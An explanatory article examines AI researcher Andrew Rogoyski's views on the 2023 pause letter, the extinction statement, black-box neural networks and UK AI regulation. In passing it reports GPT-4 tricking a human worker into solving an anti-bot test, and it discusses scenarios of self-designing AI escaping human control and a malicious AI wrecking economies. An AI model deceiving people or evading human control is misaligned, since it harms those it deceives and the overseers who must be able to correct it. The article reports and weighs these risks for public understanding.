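# Andrew Rogoyski on AI extinction risk and warnings of catastrophe

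## Who Andrew Rogoyski is and which warnings he was asked about

Andrew Rogoyski is a physicist by training who spent thirty years in the British technology industry and now works at the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI at the University of Surrey. British journalists often ask him to comment on artificial intelligence, including existential risk (human extinction or a collapse from which humanity could not recover) and present harms (damage that AI systems already do or could do now, such as misinformation, biased decisions and job loss).

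Two public warnings in the spring of 2023 put the first kind of question in the news. In March the Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014, published an open letter (the pause letter) asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a single sentence (the extinction statement) that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Rogoyski responded to both, and his career explains much about his responses.

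### From sonar to export controls

Most of what Rogoyski has said publicly about his career comes from Archives of IT's *Andrew Rogoyski* (2023), a long interview that the journalist Richard Sharpe recorded on 30 March 2023 for the charity, which collects the memories of people in computing. Rogoyski took his doctorate at King's College London, where he used high-energy lasers to turn materials into plasma, a very hot gas that gives off soft X-rays. He used computing as a tool, writing the code that ran his laser and sensors and working on large plasma simulations at the Rutherford Appleton Laboratory.

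In 1990 he joined Logica, a British software company that then did a lot of contract research for the Ministry of Defence's laboratories. His field was passive sonar, which means listening through underwater sensors for distant ships and submarines and identifying the sounds. He still cannot discuss some of that work. It brought him into contact with early AI and with the collapse of interest and funding known as an AI winter.

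He then worked in space engineering, consultancy and cyber security. The job most relevant to his later views was a secondment of about two years to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the British government, in its Office of Cyber Security and Information Assurance. His University of Surrey staff profile, *Andrew Rogoyski*, credits him with writing the first UK strategy for exporting cyber security and contributing to new export controls. He told Sharpe that the controls were an education for everyone involved. Officials knew how to stop military hardware at a border, but now they had to control software that anyone could send anywhere instantly. Companies had built some of it for purely commercial purposes, to profile people on social media, but governments could use the same tools for oppression. Anyone who tries to regulate AI faces both difficulties, because AI crosses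 borders freely and the harm depends heavily on who is using it.

Rogoyski moved to Surrey in 2020, a year he called "a time of challenge and change" in Surrey Research Park's *forging links between business and academia*. The university profile lists him as Director of Innovation and Partnerships, which the Future Towns Innovation Hub's *Andrew Rogoyski* shortens to Innovation Director. He was still at the institute in the summer of 2026, when the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) announced a paper on AI export controls that he had written with the security specialist Alan Woodward.

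His job is to bring researchers and companies together, and he is not a specialist in the theory of AI risk. The publications on his profile are mostly about X-ray lasers, sonar and military target recognition, though a more recent report covers how Thailand might adopt AI. He also advises boards at techUK, the technology industry's trade association, and at NatWest Group, the bank. When he talks about catastrophe, he draws on his engineering and government work, and he refers directly to one piece of that engineering when explaining what he thinks is wrong with current AI.

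### The black box problem

At Logica, Rogoyski worked on an expert system for sonar. An expert system is a program that applies knowledge from human specialists. The builders interviewed experts at length and encoded what they knew so that the program could reason from it when new data arrived. Operators could follow along on a screen, where the program explained in words how it had reached a conclusion and what had triggered it.

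Neural networks, the technology behind ChatGPT and similar systems, consist of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives good answers. The networks Rogoyski's colleagues tried out at Logica had two or three hidden layers (layers between input and output) and a few dozen units, and still took hours or days to train. Large models now have billions of weights. What a model has learned is spread across all of them, so an engineer who looks up one weight generally can't tell from it why the model gave a particular answer.

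This is the black box problem. People can see what goes into the system and what comes out, but Rogoyski told Archives of IT that "you've no idea actually what went on within it". He compared it to the brain, where watching a single neuron at work would not show how its activity related to a thought.

His example of why this matters, given in one sentence, was a mortgage. Suppose a bank's computer wrongly turns down an applicant. If the computer runs an expert system, the bank can trace the refusal to a particular rule, perhaps one about length of employment, tell the applicant, and rewrite the rule. If it runs a large neural network, the bank has the application form, the refusal and several billion numbers. It may be unable to tell which fact counted against the applicant, or whether the network picked up a prejudice from the decisions it was trained on. An engineer cannot simply repair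 the faulty step, because nobody can identify one. Rogoyski himself said that explaining and correcting such an error is never straightforward and "in many cases it's not possible". He said the same of self-driving cars.

Later in the interview, he described a second consequence. If nobody can establish how a system went wrong, it becomes hard to hold anyone responsible for cutting corners when they built it.

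Rogoyski did not suggest returning to expert systems, which the comparison could make sound better than they were. They failed, he said, because human experts kept learning, and each revision of the program took up more of those experts' expensive time. Neural networks learn from data, which removes much of that labour, but their builders can no longer read what they have built.

Even a mediocre neural network can refuse someone a mortgage for reasons nobody can work out. The same opacity worries people who expect far more capable systems, because they doubt that anyone can control a machine that nobody understands. The pause letter called for a pause in response to that worry.

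### What the pause letter and the extinction statement asked people to endorse

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on every AI lab to immediately pause training any system more powerful than GPT-4, the OpenAI model released two weeks earlier, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key companies. Governments should impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, the labs and independent experts were to write shared safety rules, checked by outside auditors, that would make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter called for a step back from the race to "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models", not for an end to AI research.

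It gave reasons in a series of questions, asking whether people should let machines flood the news with propaganda, automate away all jobs, build minds that might replace humanity, and risk losing control of civilisation. The first two are present or near-present harms, and the last two are existential. It then listed longer-term measures, including new regulators for AI, tracking of the largest collections of computing power, and legal liability for harm.

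The institute's page dates the letter 22 March 2023, though it became public about a week later. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the text in consultation with the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI organisations. The other signatories saw it only when the institute invited them to sign. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* dates Bengio's signature to 29 March, and The Decoder's *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio* also lists Russell as a signatory. The signatories who made headlines were Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

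The list of signatories was unreliable at first. Perrigo (2023), in *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*, counted more than 1,000 names but could not confirm that all were genuine, and noted that the name of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had appeared and then disappeared. The institute admitted that pranksters had falsely added some people after the letter leaked on social media, and said it had tightened its checks. Its page now shows 31,810 signatures. Rogoyski told Sharpe on 30 March that he had tried to sign but found the servers down.

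The second warning, published on 30 May 2023, was much shorter. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) quotes it in full: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." In *Statement on AI Risk*, the page that hosts the sentence and its signatures, the Center explains that experts found it hard to voice their gravest concerns. It says it wanted a short text to open up discussion and show how many experts shared those concerns.

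Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, headed the list of signatories. So did the heads of three leading AI companies: Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bill Gates signed, and Russell signed again. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed. This time the organisers confirmed each signature by email or personal contact.

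The two texts came out within ten weeks of each other and shared some signatories, but they commit a person to different things. The pause letter demands an action from particular companies, with a minimum length and a fallback if they refuse. The extinction statement only ranks a risk. It gives no probability, date, policy or account of how extinction would come about. Someone could sign the letter out of concern about jobs and propaganda while thinking extinction far-fetched, or sign the statement, as three chief executives did, and continue training larger models without contradicting it. Rogoyski's attempt to sign the letter in March therefore does not show what he thought of the statement published in May. The evidence for that is his comment to the Science Media Centre.

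### How a comment reaches the newspapers

The Science Media Centre is a British charity that works as a press office for science. When a big story breaks, its staff persuade scientists who know the subject "to drop everything and engage with the story", and offer them to all the major news outlets for interviews or immediate comment, according to the Centre's *roundups & rapid reactions*. The Centre handled the extinction statement this way. For new research, it has a slower service that gives scientists time to read a paper before it comes out.

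According to its *FAQs from journalists* (2016), the Science Media Centre looks for experts from respected institutions who publish in peer-reviewed journals, have a good record in their field and are willing to talk to reporters. It does not choose them for their opinions, and it warns that they may disagree. It asks them to declare any interest that a reasonable outsider might see as a conflict, but the declaration is voluntary. The Centre has about a hundred funders, most of them limited to 5 per cent of its income each, and they have no say over what it issues.

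Ten experts answered in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*, and they disagreed. Noel Sharkey of Sheffield saw no existential threat and no evidence for one. Martyn Thomas of Gresham College thought it prudent to assume a threat unless someone could prove it impossible. Rogoyski's view fell somewhere between theirs. He declared no relevant interests.

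In his reply, Thomas seems to have left the centre's questions in place above his answers. They ask what the existential risk is, whether current technology poses one, what could prevent it, and whether people should worry more about this or about nearer dangers. Rogoyski's reply shows no questions, but he probably received the same ones. If so, the centre asked him to compare extinction with nearer dangers, and his raising the comparison does not show what preoccupies him. What he put on each side of it is better evidence, because he chose that himself.

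His comment runs to about 300 words in ten short paragraphs, which is long for its kind. It records, in his own words, what he was willing to say in public soon after the news broke, but it gives little of his reasoning. He wrote that the threat "could be real", which could mean one chance in ten or one in ten thousand. Omissions are even weaker evidence, since he may have left out a danger because he thought it trivial or because he had no room. Few newspaper readers see all ten paragraphs, and an editor could accurately quote either a line about wrecked economies or one about faster drug discovery, giving readers opposite impressions of his views. He explains himself far better in the interview with Sharpe, which lasted about an hour and a half, but it took place two months before the extinction statement existed.

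## March 2023: the pause letter and the UK's plan for regulation

Sharpe interviewed Rogoyski on 30 March 2023, in a week when the British papers were covering AI heavily. The pause letter had just become public, and the government had published the 2023 White Paper, its plan for regulating AI, the day before the interview. Rogoyski discussed both in the last half hour. He thought the letter was worth signing and the government's plan was a mistake.

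### Why he tried to sign

Sharpe described the letter as a demand that Microsoft and Google stop development. Rogoyski corrected him, saying the signatories wanted "a moratorium on GPT-5, I think", not a stop to development or research. He told Archives of IT that he had tried to sign the letter himself, "but the servers had crashed". The form had asked for his accolades and gave a Nobel Prize as an example, which he found slightly intimidating. No record has turned up of him signing later, but he may have.

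Rogoyski's paraphrase, which mentioned only GPT-5, was narrower than the letter. GPT-5 was the expected name of OpenAI's next model, but the Future of Life Institute wanted every lab to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4. A moratorium on GPT-5 alone would have held back OpenAI while its rivals caught up. But Rogoyski was right that the letter did not call for a pause on other AI research.

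He supported a pause because he thought developers should take "a cold hard look" at what they were about to do, and because some breakthrough might be near. In describing the breakthrough, he mostly reported other people's fears. Some argue, he said, that artificial general intelligence (AI with the broad abilities of a person) is getting closer. Others expect AIs to start designing themselves and run away, or people to build an AI they can't control. He acknowledged "a lot of debate" about how realistic any of this was, but concluded that "we need to treat those topics very very seriously".

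Someone could agree with this modest position while thinking loss of control very unlikely, if the possible damage were large enough and the drawbacks of a six-month delay small enough. Rogoyski didn't spell out that calculation or say how likely he thought any of these outcomes were.

Rogoyski explained why the models of early 2023 had impressed him. He said an image generator could draw a hamster in a pink party hat carrying a suitcase, although nobody had ever drawn that combination. He called the example trivial, and it is weak evidence of danger, because a program can combine familiar things in new ways without being close to human intelligence. He put more weight on language, whose structure people have struggled for centuries to describe. He thought large language models (systems like ChatGPT, which learn from huge amounts of text) were picking up that structure in a way nobody yet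 understood. If GPT-3 and GPT-4 could do that, he didn't know what a model many times larger would do, and he supported a pause mostly because of that uncertainty.

### How AI might outgrow its designers

Sharpe then asked whether a superintelligence, an AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks, might create itself. He attributed the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Rogoyski answered with a joke from Douglas Adams, the comic novelist who imagined a supercomputer that designs its own successor. Rogoyski thought something like it was "the most likely line".

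In Rogoyski's account, people use intelligent AIs to design more advanced ones, then use those to design the next generation. At some point nobody can distinguish the machines' abilities from human intelligence. The machines then become too complex for people to understand, "black boxes writ large". People start this process themselves because a better tool helps them build the next one, so it doesn't require machines to become conscious or rebel.

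The black box problem gets worse each time an AI designs its successor. In 2023 people had at least designed the network and chosen how to train it. If an AI designs the network, people may not understand the design either, and after several rounds they would be relying on AI systems to explain it to them.

Rogoyski was least certain about what kind of intelligence would emerge. He wondered whether people would recognise it when it arrived, and whether it would resemble human intelligence or think and behave in "very different ways". He said nobody could predict that yet. This matters for safety because people usually judge whether someone is trustworthy by assuming that the other person thinks roughly as they do. If an AI thought very differently, that assumption could be wrong without anyone noticing.

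He gave no date or probability. "Most likely" seems to describe how superintelligence would arrive if it did, not to predict that it will. He also didn't explain why each generation would keep improving on the last, when cost or a shortage of good ideas might slow the process, or how a machine that nobody understands would go on to harm anyone. People already depend on plenty of things they don't understand, so expecting catastrophe also requires a reason to think the machine would pursue something people don't want and be able to get it. Bostrom and others have offered such reasons, but Rogoyski did not repeat them in the interview.

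### The objections to the letter

Many AI researchers disliked the letter, including some whose work it cited. Margaret Mitchell, who once oversaw AI ethics research at Google, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute replied in its FAQs that most researchers consider total training computation a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold. This answers the complaint in principle, but the institute didn't specify the threshold.

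A threshold might also miss much of the danger. AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, a newsletter post from the same week, argued that new abilities and risks would come mainly from companies building existing models into thousands of apps. Developers were also shrinking the models. One in the same class as GPT-3 could already run on a 2020 MacBook, and a pause on giant training runs would not affect it. This is a good argument against relying on a pause alone, but it does less to answer Rogoyski's worry about what the next, much larger models might be able to do.

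A second complaint was that the letter hyped AI. Mitchell and three others who co-wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, responded in a joint statement. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations. AI Snake Oil added that exaggerating what the models could do helped the companies by making them look like the makers of "otherworldly tools".

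The Future of Life Institute answered that it knew of no natural law that would prevent AI from matching the best humans at almost any task, and that many leading researchers thought this achievable, though it admitted it might be wrong. It also noted that researchers had shown in 2022 that a model built to find medicines could design biochemical weapons instead, and that OpenAI had documented how GPT-4 could trick a human worker into solving a test meant to keep bots out. These cases show that a system can be dangerous well short of human-level intelligence, but not that human-level intelligence is close, which was the claim the critics were calling hype.

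The most heated objection was that the letter drew attention away from people whom AI was already hurting. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell told Reuters. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies how AI affects society, said that a focus on hypothetical risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". AI Snake Oil pointed out that while the letter warned of floods of deliberate propaganda, careless use of AI was already spreading errors. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found mistakes in 41. The letter also raised the possibility of the end of all jobs, at a time when workers who filtered toxic material for ChatGPT were earning less than two dollars an hour.

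The Future of Life Institute said it also cared about present harms, listed several, and called the two sets of problems "not mutually exclusive". That is true of the problems themselves, and the letter proposed auditing and legal liability, which would help with both. But the critics argued that politicians and journalists have limited attention, and the institute had put a pause in the headline. The institute also confirmed that the pause would not cover systems already on the market, so the pause would not have helped the people the critics had in mind.

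Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, another researcher cited in the letter, doubted that the two kinds of risk were so separate. She had argued that AI already in use could influence decisions about climate change and nuclear war. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks," she told Reuters.

### Bias and toxic text

Rogoyski isn't clearly on either side of this argument. A few minutes after describing his attempt to sign the letter, he talked about bias in AI systems, a harm the letter's critics had studied for years. Sharpe had raised the subject by asking whether bias was built in, but Rogoyski answered readily and in some detail.

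Companies train large language models on huge collections of text from books and the internet. This text, written over many years, contains its writers' prejudices. Rogoyski's example was the discussion site Reddit, which he said was among the sources for GPT and can contain "some fairly extreme pieces of human writing". The model absorbs this material too. Developers then adjust the trained model to play down the worst of it and try to catch the rest when people use the system.

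He thought this was unavoidable at the time, because nobody could build models that large without those collections. Builders therefore try to correct the model after it has learned the material. They can catch an insult fairly easily, but a slight tendency to rate one group of applicants below another is much harder to catch, because no single answer looks wrong.

So he shared the critics' concern about what AI was already doing, but not their view that talk of powerful AI was mostly hype. He said "there's something serious going on here" about the same models they accused the institute of exaggerating. He never suggested that worrying about one danger meant neglecting the other. Both concerns led him to want stronger rules than the government was proposing.

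### The plan to leave AI to existing regulators

The UK government's White Paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), set out five principles. AI should be safe, fair and suitably transparent, someone should be accountable for it, and people should be able to contest harmful decisions. The principles would not have legal force at first. Regulators would apply them using their existing powers, with the Financial Conduct Authority overseeing AI in finance and the medicines regulator overseeing AI in medical devices. Ministers expected to legislate later, when Parliament had time, to require regulators to have "due regard" to the principles, but they would drop that step if the voluntary version worked.

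Sharpe suggested that Britain was trying to attract business with softer rules than Europe's, and that this was dangerous. Rogoyski agreed and called the plan "misjudged". He said it surprised him, because he thought officials had been doing serious work on the subject. His institute had contributed to government consultations on it.

Rogoyski first accused the government of "kicking the can down the road". He said it had told the regulators to deal with AI and might force them to do so in a couple of years. If anything, he understated the plan's weakness, because the proposed duty would only require a regulator to show that it had taken account of the principles, and it could then decide that its sector needed no action. The government also reported that some regulators feared they had no legal basis for applying the principles. The Oxford Internet Institute wanted ministers to give the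 principles legal force immediately.

Ministers wanted to see how the principles worked before legislating, arguing that rigid laws might hold back useful products and would quickly become outdated. Industry strongly supported this. The argument is reasonable when mistakes are small and reversible, but less convincing to someone who thinks a breakthrough may be near, as Rogoyski did.

His second criticism was that AI "doesn't operate within sectors". He thought it was "a nonsense" for a health regulator and a finance regulator to set different rules for the same technology. He said the European Union had considered a similar arrangement and rejected it, partly because it was impractical. He also said that Britain was out of step with the EU, the United States and even China. His claim about the United States was weaker, because *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025),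 a history of British AI policy, describes the UK as less cautious than the EU but more willing than the US to address risks.

The government thought it was a strength to have different rules for different sectors. A chatbot that handles queries for an online clothing shop can do little damage, but a similar one that helps diagnose patients could kill someone. Ministers argued that regulators who know medicine or banking are better placed to judge such risks, and that a new AI regulator would cause confusion and probably clash with existing ones. A team inside government would watch for risks that fell between regulators' remits, including "high impact but low probability" ones such as existential risk from artificial general intelligence. The journal article *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* also found that a sector-led approach could produce rules well suited to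 their context. AI Snake Oil, which opposed the pause, called for product safety rules because harms differ so much between applications.

The government had the better argument about the uses of AI. A hospital and a bank should face different rules even if they buy the same software. Rogoyski's criticism is much stronger when applied to the underlying model. Suppose a language model absorbs a prejudice from its training text, and a bank, a hospital and a recruitment agency all build products on it. Three regulators can each tell the firm in their own sector to fix its product, but none has clear authority over the company that trained the model.

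The UK government conceded most of this in a case study within the White Paper. It wrote that a defect in such a model could quickly affect every product built on it, and that large language models were unlikely to fall directly within "the remit of any single regulator". It still considered specific action premature, but raised the possibility of requiring companies to report models above a certain size, measured by the computing power used in training. Two days later, the Future of Life Institute suggested a similar measure for the pause. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the government had acknowledged in 2021 that sector regulators might contradict one another, and by mid-2025 it had still not regulated the development of the most advanced models.

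### Who answers when AI fails

Near the end of the discussion, Sharpe asked why anyone should trust companies like Microsoft and Google with AI, citing earlier computing failures, including the Post Office's Horizon system and Cambridge Analytica. Rogoyski said that technology companies had done a lot of good, but that the pursuit of profit and the need to be first to market had given the industry "an unfortunate track record". He thought Microsoft in particular might have over-extended itself. He said that the first time one of its AI assistants leaked a company's private information online, people would ask how Microsoft could have put so much behind such an immature product.

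Rogoyski knew something about failed computer systems from his work in the 2000s at Charteris, a consultancy, where he hired out expert witnesses for disputes over large IT contracts. Two of the witnesses worked on the long court battle between the broadcaster BSkyB and the IT supplier EDS. He remembered salesmen promising one thing and engineers delivering another. Lawyers in such disputes can compare the contract with the finished system to find out who promised what, but they have much less evidence to work with when the system is a black box.

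Rogoyski called accountability "one of the critical issues that's missing from the development of AI". He wanted individuals as well as companies to answer for mistakes, "in order that we take a more considered approach". He had in mind both punishment after a mistake and caution before one, since an executive who expects to answer personally for a bad release has a reason to delay it.

The DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* made a related point against the pause letter. It traced AI's harms to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems" and called for regulation focused on transparency and accountability. The UK government listed accountability among its five principles but thought it "too soon to make decisions about liability". It worried that putting too much responsibility on the companies that build large models would hamper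 innovation, and that putting it on the businesses that use them would discourage adoption.

Rogoyski didn't say who should be held responsible. In his mortgage example, it might be the bank executive who bought the system, the supplier who adapted it or the developer who trained the model. He also didn't say whether he had fines, dismissal or prosecution in mind. But his demand doesn't depend on solving the black box problem. Even if nobody can explain why the system refused a particular applicant, somebody decided it was ready to use, and a regulator can ask that person what tests they ran first.

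## May 2023: the extinction statement and the dangers he thought more likely

When the extinction statement came out two months after the interview, Rogoyski took it seriously but focused on other dangers. He told the Science Media Centre that the threat "could be real" but that "the method might not be quite what we expect". He said AI could do great damage if businesses adopted it faster than society could adapt, if false information overwhelmed people, or if a malicious AI wrecked the economy.

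After naming the first two dangers, a jobs crisis and a flood of falsehood, he added, "That's without a super-intelligent AI." So he thought fairly ordinary AI could cause either one. He mentioned malicious AI after that remark and didn't say how capable it would have to be.

### An economic shock like Covid or the war in Ukraine

Rogoyski's "abiding concern" was the pace of adoption. If companies took up AI very quickly, it could displace jobs, disrupt business sectors and alter global supply chains all at once, causing a shock like those from Covid and the war in Ukraine. He expected people to find new jobs, skills and careers in the long term, but thought society "just won't have time to adapt" before the shock hit.

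His argument depends more on speed than on the total number of jobs lost. If AI eliminated three million British jobs over thirty years, employers could achieve much of the yearly reduction of 100,000 by not replacing people who retire. If those jobs went in three years, a million people a year would be looking for work, many of them in mid-career and with the same outdated skills.

The two shocks he chose were very large. UK gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces, fell by 10.0 per cent in 2020, according to the Office for National Statistics (ONS). It fell by 22.1 per cent from its pre-pandemic peak to its lowest point, mostly in a single quarter. The ONS called the 2020 fall the largest on record, and older Bank of England figures suggest it was the worst since the Great Frost of 1709. GDP did not pass its pre-pandemic level until the last quarter of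 2021, and then by only 0.6 per cent on the latest ONS estimate.

The war in Ukraine affected Britain mainly through prices. The ONS reported that consumer prices rose by 11.1 per cent in the year to October 2022, a 41-year high according to the House of Commons Library's *Rising cost of living in the UK* (2022). The Institute for Government, a think tank, put the average annual gas bill at £1,100 in 2022, up from £600 a year earlier. It said an average household's energy bill would have passed £4,000 if the government had not capped unit prices.

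The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), Britain's official forecaster, tracks how much people have left to spend after tax and inflation. The OBR's *Why has real household disposable income been stronger than forecast* gives a fall of 1.9 per cent per person in 2022-23, the largest in any financial year since records began in 1956-57. In March 2023 the OBR had expected a fall of 3.7 per cent, so the drop looked about twice as large when Rogoyski made his comparison. World prices for goods were already rising before the invasion, according to the OBR's *Developments in the outlook for household living standards*, so the war was not the only cause.

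These figures illustrate what Rogoyski meant by a shock, but AI would probably cause a different kind. Many businesses that closed in the lockdowns could reopen and take their staff back, whereas someone replaced by a machine may have no job to return to. AI might also raise output while cutting employment, so GDP could look healthy throughout. But governments would have some warning, because companies need months or years to rebuild their work around new software, while a lockdown takes effect within days. Rogoyski did not estimate how many jobs might go or how quickly.

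### What he had said about jobs in March

Twelve weeks earlier, on 8 March 2023, Rogoyski had sounded much calmer. In *Why we shouldn't worry about AI taking our jobs (yet)* (Rogoyski, 2023), he asked whether technology like ChatGPT would displace human work and answered, "Probably not, at least in the short term."

His main reason was that the technology wasn't reliable enough. Language models produced plausible nonsense, and Meta had withdrawn one of its own, Galactica, in less than a week. A media company that used an AI writer would still need a human editor to avoid embarrassment. Artists had begun legal action over the use of their work to train image generators. He also wrote that people adapt, and that writers were saving time by using ChatGPT for first drafts and then editing them.

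In May he said society wouldn't have time to adapt, describing what could happen if adoption went very fast. This doesn't quite contradict what he wrote in March, when he was discussing the short term and the tools then available. He made an exception then for artificial general intelligence, after which "all bets are off". Both times he expected people to cope eventually.

He seems to have become more worried about the speed. OpenAI released GPT-4 six days after the March article, and in May he wrote that the past six months of generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other material) had made the technology's power "perfectly clear". That may have changed his emphasis, though he didn't say so. The March argument was also weaker than it looked, because if one editor with a language model can do the work of three writers, the publisher still needs humans, but fewer of them.

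### False information and malicious AI

Even in March, misuse worried Rogoyski more than unemployment. He wrote that trolls and scammers had taken only a few days to start cloning people's voices with a new AI tool, and that ChatGPT could create malicious software. He also thought the believability of AI-written text was itself becoming a problem.

In May he made this his second route to disaster, "being overwhelmed by false information". He said people had already done each other a lot of harm through social media, and he asked readers to imagine a malicious AI that could manipulate "what we perceive to be true". AI makes this easier mainly by reducing the work needed to fake evidence. People starting a rumour used to have to write the posts and forge the documents by hand, but a language model can produce thousands of versions, each aimed at a different audience. Once people know this,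 they may also stop believing genuine recordings and reports.

This was the least controversial part of his comment. Three of the other nine experts in the round-up, Martyn Thomas, Maria Liakata of Queen Mary University of London and Tony Cohn of Leeds, also named false information as a danger. Cohn advised people to check claims against original or reputable sources, and noted that language models often cite sources that do not exist. His advice is sensible for one doubtful article, but few people have time to check everything they read, and a large increase in false material would make that even harder.

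For his third route, Rogoyski asked readers to imagine how easily a malicious AI could "wreck our fragile economies". He called this much simpler than the plot of the *Terminator* films, in which a military computer called Skynet tries to exterminate humanity.

"Malicious AI" could mean a tool that criminals or a hostile state use to attack banks, power supplies or shipping. Such a tool wouldn't need to be superintelligent, and the malware Rogoyski mentioned in March would be an early form of it. Christian Schroeder de Witt, an Oxford researcher in the same round-up, thought the real threat was abuse by "incompetent or malicious users". The phrase could also mean an AI that developed hostile aims of its own and pursued them while people tried to stop it. That AI would have to be far more capable than anything available in 2023, though perhaps still short of superintelligence, because disrupting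 an economy is easier than running one. Rogoyski's contrast with Skynet fits the first meaning better, but he didn't say which he meant.

He didn't explain how the attack would work either. The energy crisis gives some support to the word "fragile", because trouble in energy markets helped cause a record fall in British living standards, but it gives less support to "easy". The government capped prices within months and incomes fell by about half as much as the OBR had forecast, so an attacker would have to do damage faster than governments could repair it.

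### Whether any of this could cause extinction

Nello Cristianini, professor of artificial intelligence at Bath, made the most damaging objection to Rogoyski's argument, though he was criticising the extinction statement and not Rogoyski. He complained that the signatories had not indicated what could kill eight billion people. "Certainly not unemployment, nor misinformation," he wrote, and he also ruled out digital addiction and discrimination. He recalled that Sam Altman, when asked twice at a US Senate hearing for his worst case, had given only a fear of causing "significant harm to the world". In an article on the technology site Stuff (2023), Cristianini said the signatories were reputable and meant well, but that such wording was bound to cause alarm and they should be more specific.

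Cristianini lists two of Rogoyski's three dangers among the things that could not cause extinction. He is clearly right about unemployment, and Rogoyski's own comparison with Covid supports him, since Britain recovered from Covid and Rogoyski expected people to recover from an AI shock too. An economic collapse would be an existential risk only if humanity could never recover from it, and Rogoyski gave no reason to expect that.

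Misinformation is less straightforward because it could make other dangers worse. Thomas suggested that existing AI could produce fake evidence convincing enough to tip a conflict into nuclear war. It might also persuade people to ignore climate change until it became unstoppable, or make so many people distrust medicine that infections overwhelmed health systems. In each case the deaths would come from war, climate change or disease, and AI would have removed a safeguard against them. Cristianini was therefore too quick to rule misinformation out, but each scenario requires several things to go wrong, and Rogoyski didn't set any of them out.

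Thomas also argued for taking superintelligence seriously. He asked readers to imagine many superintelligent aliens with access to the internet, and to consider whether they could find a way to eliminate humans, perhaps by designing a succession of deadly viruses and getting somebody to make them. If nobody can prove that impossible, he thought it prudent to treat it as a threat. This is a good reason not to dismiss the idea, but the standard is very easy to meet, since people can prove very few things impossible. Neither his argument nor Rogoyski's "could be real" supports the signatories' claim that the risk belongs alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

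The Center for AI Safety had published some scenarios on its website, though not in its one-sentence statement. The BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* listed four: people could use drug-discovery tools to build chemical weapons, misinformation could destabilise society, a few people could gain control of AI and use it for surveillance and censorship, or humans could become helplessly dependent on machines. The Center's *AI Risk* adds engineered pandemics and competition between developers. Rogoyski didn't mention chemical weapons or pandemics, which meet Cristianini's request for something that could kill people directly, although killing everyone with them would be much harder.

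However, the Center had already listed and described his second danger, the method he thought people might not expect. The killer robots came mostly from films and headlines. Oscar Mendez Maldonado, a robotics lecturer at Surrey, made this point in the round-up, calling the document much more realistic than the coverage because it was about people misusing AI. He must have meant the Center's longer material, since the one-sentence statement doesn't mention misuse.

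Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, had deliberately kept the sentence short. He told The New York Times, in *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*, that a long menu of possible interventions "dilutes the message", and that he wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the specific risks. This explains the vagueness but partly supports Cristianini's point, since hundreds of people can sign such a sentence without agreeing on what they are afraid of.

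### The charge that extinction is a distraction

Others in the round-up thought that talking about extinction was itself harmful. Noel Sharkey, who saw no evidence of an existential threat, said AI systems used in policing, justice, job interviews and airports were inaccurate and prejudiced against women, disabled people and people of colour. He said that looking for risks that might never exist distracted from fixing these systems.

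Sharkey's examples were better supported than Rogoyski's. Researchers had already documented biased systems, whereas Rogoyski twice asked readers to imagine a malicious AI and cited no case of one. But nobody can produce direct evidence of an extinction that hasn't happened, so anyone judging the risk has to rely on indirect signs, such as how quickly AI systems are improving and whether their builders can control them. Sharkey didn't discuss those signs in his short comment.

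Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, went further. She suspected that technology companies were using hypothetical futures to divert attention from their own decisions, just as governments were drafting rules. She argued that if people blame AI, they stop blaming the organisations that build it. Thomas, who took extinction far more seriously, also warned that companies asking for regulation might be trying to hold back competitors.

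Rogoyski had called for individuals and companies to be held accountable for AI's mistakes, so he and Aitken wanted much the same thing. But his phrase "malicious AI" is open to her criticism, because it attributes malice to the machine and leaves out whoever built or used it. Aitken's own account is weak in a different way, because she described AI systems as programs that "do what they are programmed to do", which fits an expert system better than a neural network that has learned from data.

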